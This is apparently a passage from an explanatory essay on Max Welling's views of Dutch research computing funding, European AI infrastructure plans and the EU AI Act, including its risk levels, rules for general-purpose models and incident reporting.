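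The two organisations asked the government for an extra €165 million a year for digital research infrastructure. According to their report, the Netherlands has fallen from seventh to twentieth in a European ranking of supercomputing power. The ranking covers academic and research machines, includes each country's share of the EuroHPC machines, and adjusts for the size of each economy. On that measure the Netherlands has less than a third of Germany's capacity and about a fifteenth of Finland's. Use of Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, almost doubled between 2022 and 2024, while national budgets have hardly risen since 2019.

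According to an internal note by the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), parliament did not request the report and the ministry did not formally commission it, but the ministry encouraged it and saw it as a basis for future policy. The minister sent it to parliament on 10 December 2025 with the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025). NWO and SURF would receive or distribute much of the money, so they are hardly neutral judges of how much the country needs. The ranking is harder to dismiss because it is based on a public list of supercomputers and on national income figures.

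How far would €165 million go? At the prices on Welling's slide, it would pay for one training run at the top of his range, with €65 million left over, or for 16 at the bottom. But much of the money is for other things:

| Purpose | Extra per year |
|---|---|
| National infrastructure | €51.5 million |
| Local facilities at institutions | €63.5 million |
| Data-intensive research | €50 million |

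These sums have to cover storage, networks and security as well as computers. The leading models have also become much more expensive to train since 2023. Developers seldom publish the cost, but if it had only doubled every year, the top of Welling's range would now be €800 million, almost five years of the entire Dutch request.

Dutch universities can't hope to compete with the largest companies in training models, and NWO and SURF did not propose that they try. Universities need compute for other work, such as adapting existing models to a scientific problem or examining how they behave. That work costs far less, and better chips and methods have made it much cheaper to train a model as good as those of 2023. A shortage of computing power for running models may be more pressing. The new Dutch facility is mainly for training and adapting scientific models, and NWO and SURF expect a growing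 need to run models on a large scale. Welling's figures from 2023 do not include the cost of running models.

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a partnership that would build "gigafactories" where researchers and companies could develop advanced AI. She likened the plan to CERN, and experts welcomed it, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). As Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) explains, €150 billion of the €200 billion announced was a pledge from a business initiative, so the total is not a measure of public spending, let alone of what universities will be able to use.

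Building more computing centres does not remove Europe's dependence on suppliers, which was Welling's point about Nvidia. A public laboratory that buys Nvidia's chips still depends on Nvidia. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026), two researchers at Welling's university, raise a related concern in *The AI Gigafactory* about hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies.

Even with the current plans, Europe will probably have only a small share of the world's AI compute. *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario for Europe up to 2031, projects that Europe will host 3–5% by the end of the decade, against about 70% in the United States and 15% in China. The forecast rests on other projections, and it counts all computers located in Europe, whoever owns them. But even if its figure for Europe is several times too low, Europe would still be far behind the United States.

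Public research projects can instead offer openness about how a model was trained. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, had released a language model called Prelude 9B. It has about nine billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the number on Welling's slide. The consortium also published the training code, the logs and a large part of the training data, so researchers at any European university can study how the model learned.

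## Regulation by level of risk and the EU AI Act

Welling gave his most specific known advice on regulating AI in two bullet points about opportunities and dangers, on slides from October 2023. In the first, he warns that "regulating nothing" is bad for the Netherlands, adding "forbidding nothing or everything" in brackets, and recommends regulating "the applications" by level of risk. In the second, he says that dangers are hard to foresee and recommends forming a "rapid response team". The quotations are literal translations, except for "rapid response team", which he wrote in English.

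The remark in brackets is odd, because forbidding everything is not the same as regulating nothing. He probably meant that at either extreme, regulators avoid their main task of deciding which uses to allow and on what terms.

The same slides, from 2023, list ethical frameworks among the conditions for the Netherlands to succeed in AI. Welling and van Harmelen's 2019 list of ingredients included nothing similar. They gave no advice on regulation then, but they did mention problems that regulators worry about. They called privacy and security hugely important for connected devices, and pointed out that a system trained to spot melanomas on white skin could fail completely on darker skin. An ethical framework doesn't have to be a law, and Welling did not specify who should write it.

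In another set of slides, prepared in 2023 for investment professionals, Welling wrote more briefly that regulation "must curb dangers". He also warned that deepfakes and fake news may be bad for democracy. The slides don't mention the risk levels or the response team, so they confirm that he wanted some regulation but add little about what kind.

### The Act's levels of risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, follows the principle in his first bullet point. According to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, the law has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level covers uses that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Companies may sell systems for these uses if the systems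 meet requirements on risk management, data and record-keeping. At the third level, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no rules for most other uses.

This avoids both of Welling's extremes. But the match is weak evidence that he reached this view independently, because the Commission had proposed the risk levels in 2021 and they were familiar by the time he gave his talk. Delta, Delft University of Technology's magazine, described the draft in much the same way, with surveillance systems banned, CV assessment regulated and other applications free. Welling's slides do not mention the Act, and he may have been endorsing the proposal or just repeating the best-known idea in the debate.

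Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating by risk is the right approach but that important provisions of the Act do not really follow it.

Much of the Act does not apply yet. In mid-2026 EU lawmakers amended it with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

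| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
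| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Because of the delay, companies do not yet have to follow the part of the Act that most resembles Welling's advice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", arguing that they only give the EU more time.

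The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Welling does not mention either exemption in his slides, although they matter a good deal to a university professor.

### Rules for models or only for their uses

The Act regulates applications, but it also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal during the negotiations. Whatever the models are used for, their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Many open-source models are subject to lighter duties. Developers of the most powerful models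 must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. The model on Welling's slide had about a trillion parameters and a trillion words of training text, so it would have needed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, counting each word as one token. His numbers are too round to place the model firmly above or below the threshold, but he was clearly describing the kind of model that lawmakers wanted to single out.

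It is unclear whether he wanted rules only for applications. He knew the difference between models and applications, since he had described foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, as a base for many specialised offshoots on an earlier slide. Lawmakers were also still negotiating the rules for such models that October, so the word "applications" may have been deliberate. But he did not write "only", and he may have qualified the point when he spoke. He was working for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had an interest in whether the rules also covered the models themselves.

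The case for regulating only the uses of AI is that a general-purpose model has no fixed level of risk. The same chatbot can write a joke about a minister or reject a job applicant. An employer who uses it for recruitment knows who might be harmed and can check the decisions, while the developer cannot anticipate its thousands of uses. Rules for the model also burden harmless uses, and small developers and universities find compliance hardest.

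Business leaders from Siemens, Airbus, Renault and many other companies made part of this case in 2023, in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions. They objected that the Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", and expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, from LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, focused more on research. LAION argued that treating every foundation model as high-risk could make it difficult or impossible to develop open-source ones in Europe.

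Neither letter fully supports the argument. The business leaders wanted the authorities to enforce safety testing before new models are introduced, which would regulate the models themselves. LAION lists the intended application among the factors that determine a system's risk, but it also lists the training data and the computing power, which developers largely settle before anyone has chosen a use.

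Researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute in the United States took the other side while lawmakers were still drafting the Act. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, they wanted Europe to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* also warns that narrow methods of evaluation could become a "superficial checkbox exercise".

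There are good reasons to regulate some models directly. A flaw from training can carry over into every product built on a model, and the companies selling those products usually can't see the training data or retrain the model. A model that can help people break into computer systems is dangerous as soon as a criminal gets access to it, and criminals do not follow rules for high-risk uses. In Welling's own field, someone could change the target of a model that proposes molecules for capturing CO2 so that it proposes toxic ones instead.

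AI systems can also cause harm before any commercial use. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when systems cause harm, including during testing. These incidents also expose a weakness in the exemption for research and testing, which makes most sense when an experiment's effects stay in the laboratory.

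The 2023 warning about models was partly a prediction, and incidents since then have strengthened it. They do not prove that the Act's particular duties work or that 10²⁵ operations is the right threshold. But regulating only uses has become hard to defend for the most capable models, though it is still reasonable for small or specialised ones. The Dutch government has moved towards controls on models as well. In September 2026 it published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

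### What a rapid response team would add

Risk levels work for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The requirements for high-risk systems have the same limit, since providers must identify and address "reasonably foreseeable risks" (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Welling proposed his response team for dangers that are hard to foresee. He did not specify its members or powers, or whether it would be Dutch or European, though the bullet point above it is about the Netherlands. The name suggests a small group of experts who could investigate a new danger within days and either advise ministers or act themselves.

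Lawmakers can amend the Act to cover new dangers, but only slowly. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes were circulating well before the Act passed, and Welling was warning investors about deepfakes in 2023. The ban on such apps applies only from 2 December 2026. A response team probably could not have banned them itself, but it could have pressed the police and regulators to use existing law sooner.

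The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. This requirement will probably have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 for most uses. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

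The AI Office is the closest thing in the Act to Welling's team. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to new risks, the Office can evaluate models, and the Commission can restrict a dangerous model's access to the European market. But the Office mainly deals with general-purpose models, and it works through information requests, evaluations and formal decisions. If criminals combined several small models into a new kind of fraud, national authorities would mostly be responsible for responding. Welling's team could add people on call to examine any AI danger, whichever authority is responsible for it.

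The business leaders' letter made a similar proposal for an EU body of experts that would keep adapting the rules as risks emerged. Its signatories wanted this body instead of detailed legislation, with the law limited to broad principles. Welling recommended his team in addition to regulation by risk, so the similarity does not mean that he shared their position.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models relies more on prevention. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the chapter as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but question whether the authorities can enforce it and whether it will keep up with the technology. If its rules fall behind, a response team becomes more useful.

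### Welling and the open letters

Welling did not sign the business leaders' letter. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who now advises Welling's company CuspAI, and two founders of the Dutch navigation company TomTom. Welling also did not sign LAION's letter, which ELLIS supported as an organisation. Three of the scientists who founded ELLIS with him, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Bernhard Schölkopf, supported it individually. He had left the ELLIS board by then, so he may have had no part in its decision. He did not necessarily disagree with the letter, as LAION may never have asked him to sign. One of LAION's requests, for public supercomputers for AI research, fits what he recommended a few months later.

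His view of the final law does not appear in the sources examined, which include his slides, the 2019 paper, several interviews and the lists of signatories to these two letters. He may well have discussed it in the Dutch press or on a podcast. The most promising place to look is his newspaper article with Snoek and de Rijke, which appeared around the time negotiators agreed on the Act, although de Rijke's introduction to the article on his University of Amsterdam page does not mention the law.

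By 2025 the argument had shifted to whether to delay the Act and how to enforce it. That summer, 44 chief executives asked the Commission to postpone it by two years. In *By regulating AI we can prevent harm*, Stikker (2025) debated the request with one of them, Stef van Grieken of the biotechnology company Cradle. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed any delay. According to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed another letter, which urged the Commission to make full use of its authority over the most powerful models. Whether Welling signed any of the three letters remains unverified. His signature would be better evidence of his view of the Act than the slides are, because each letter takes a position on the law itself.
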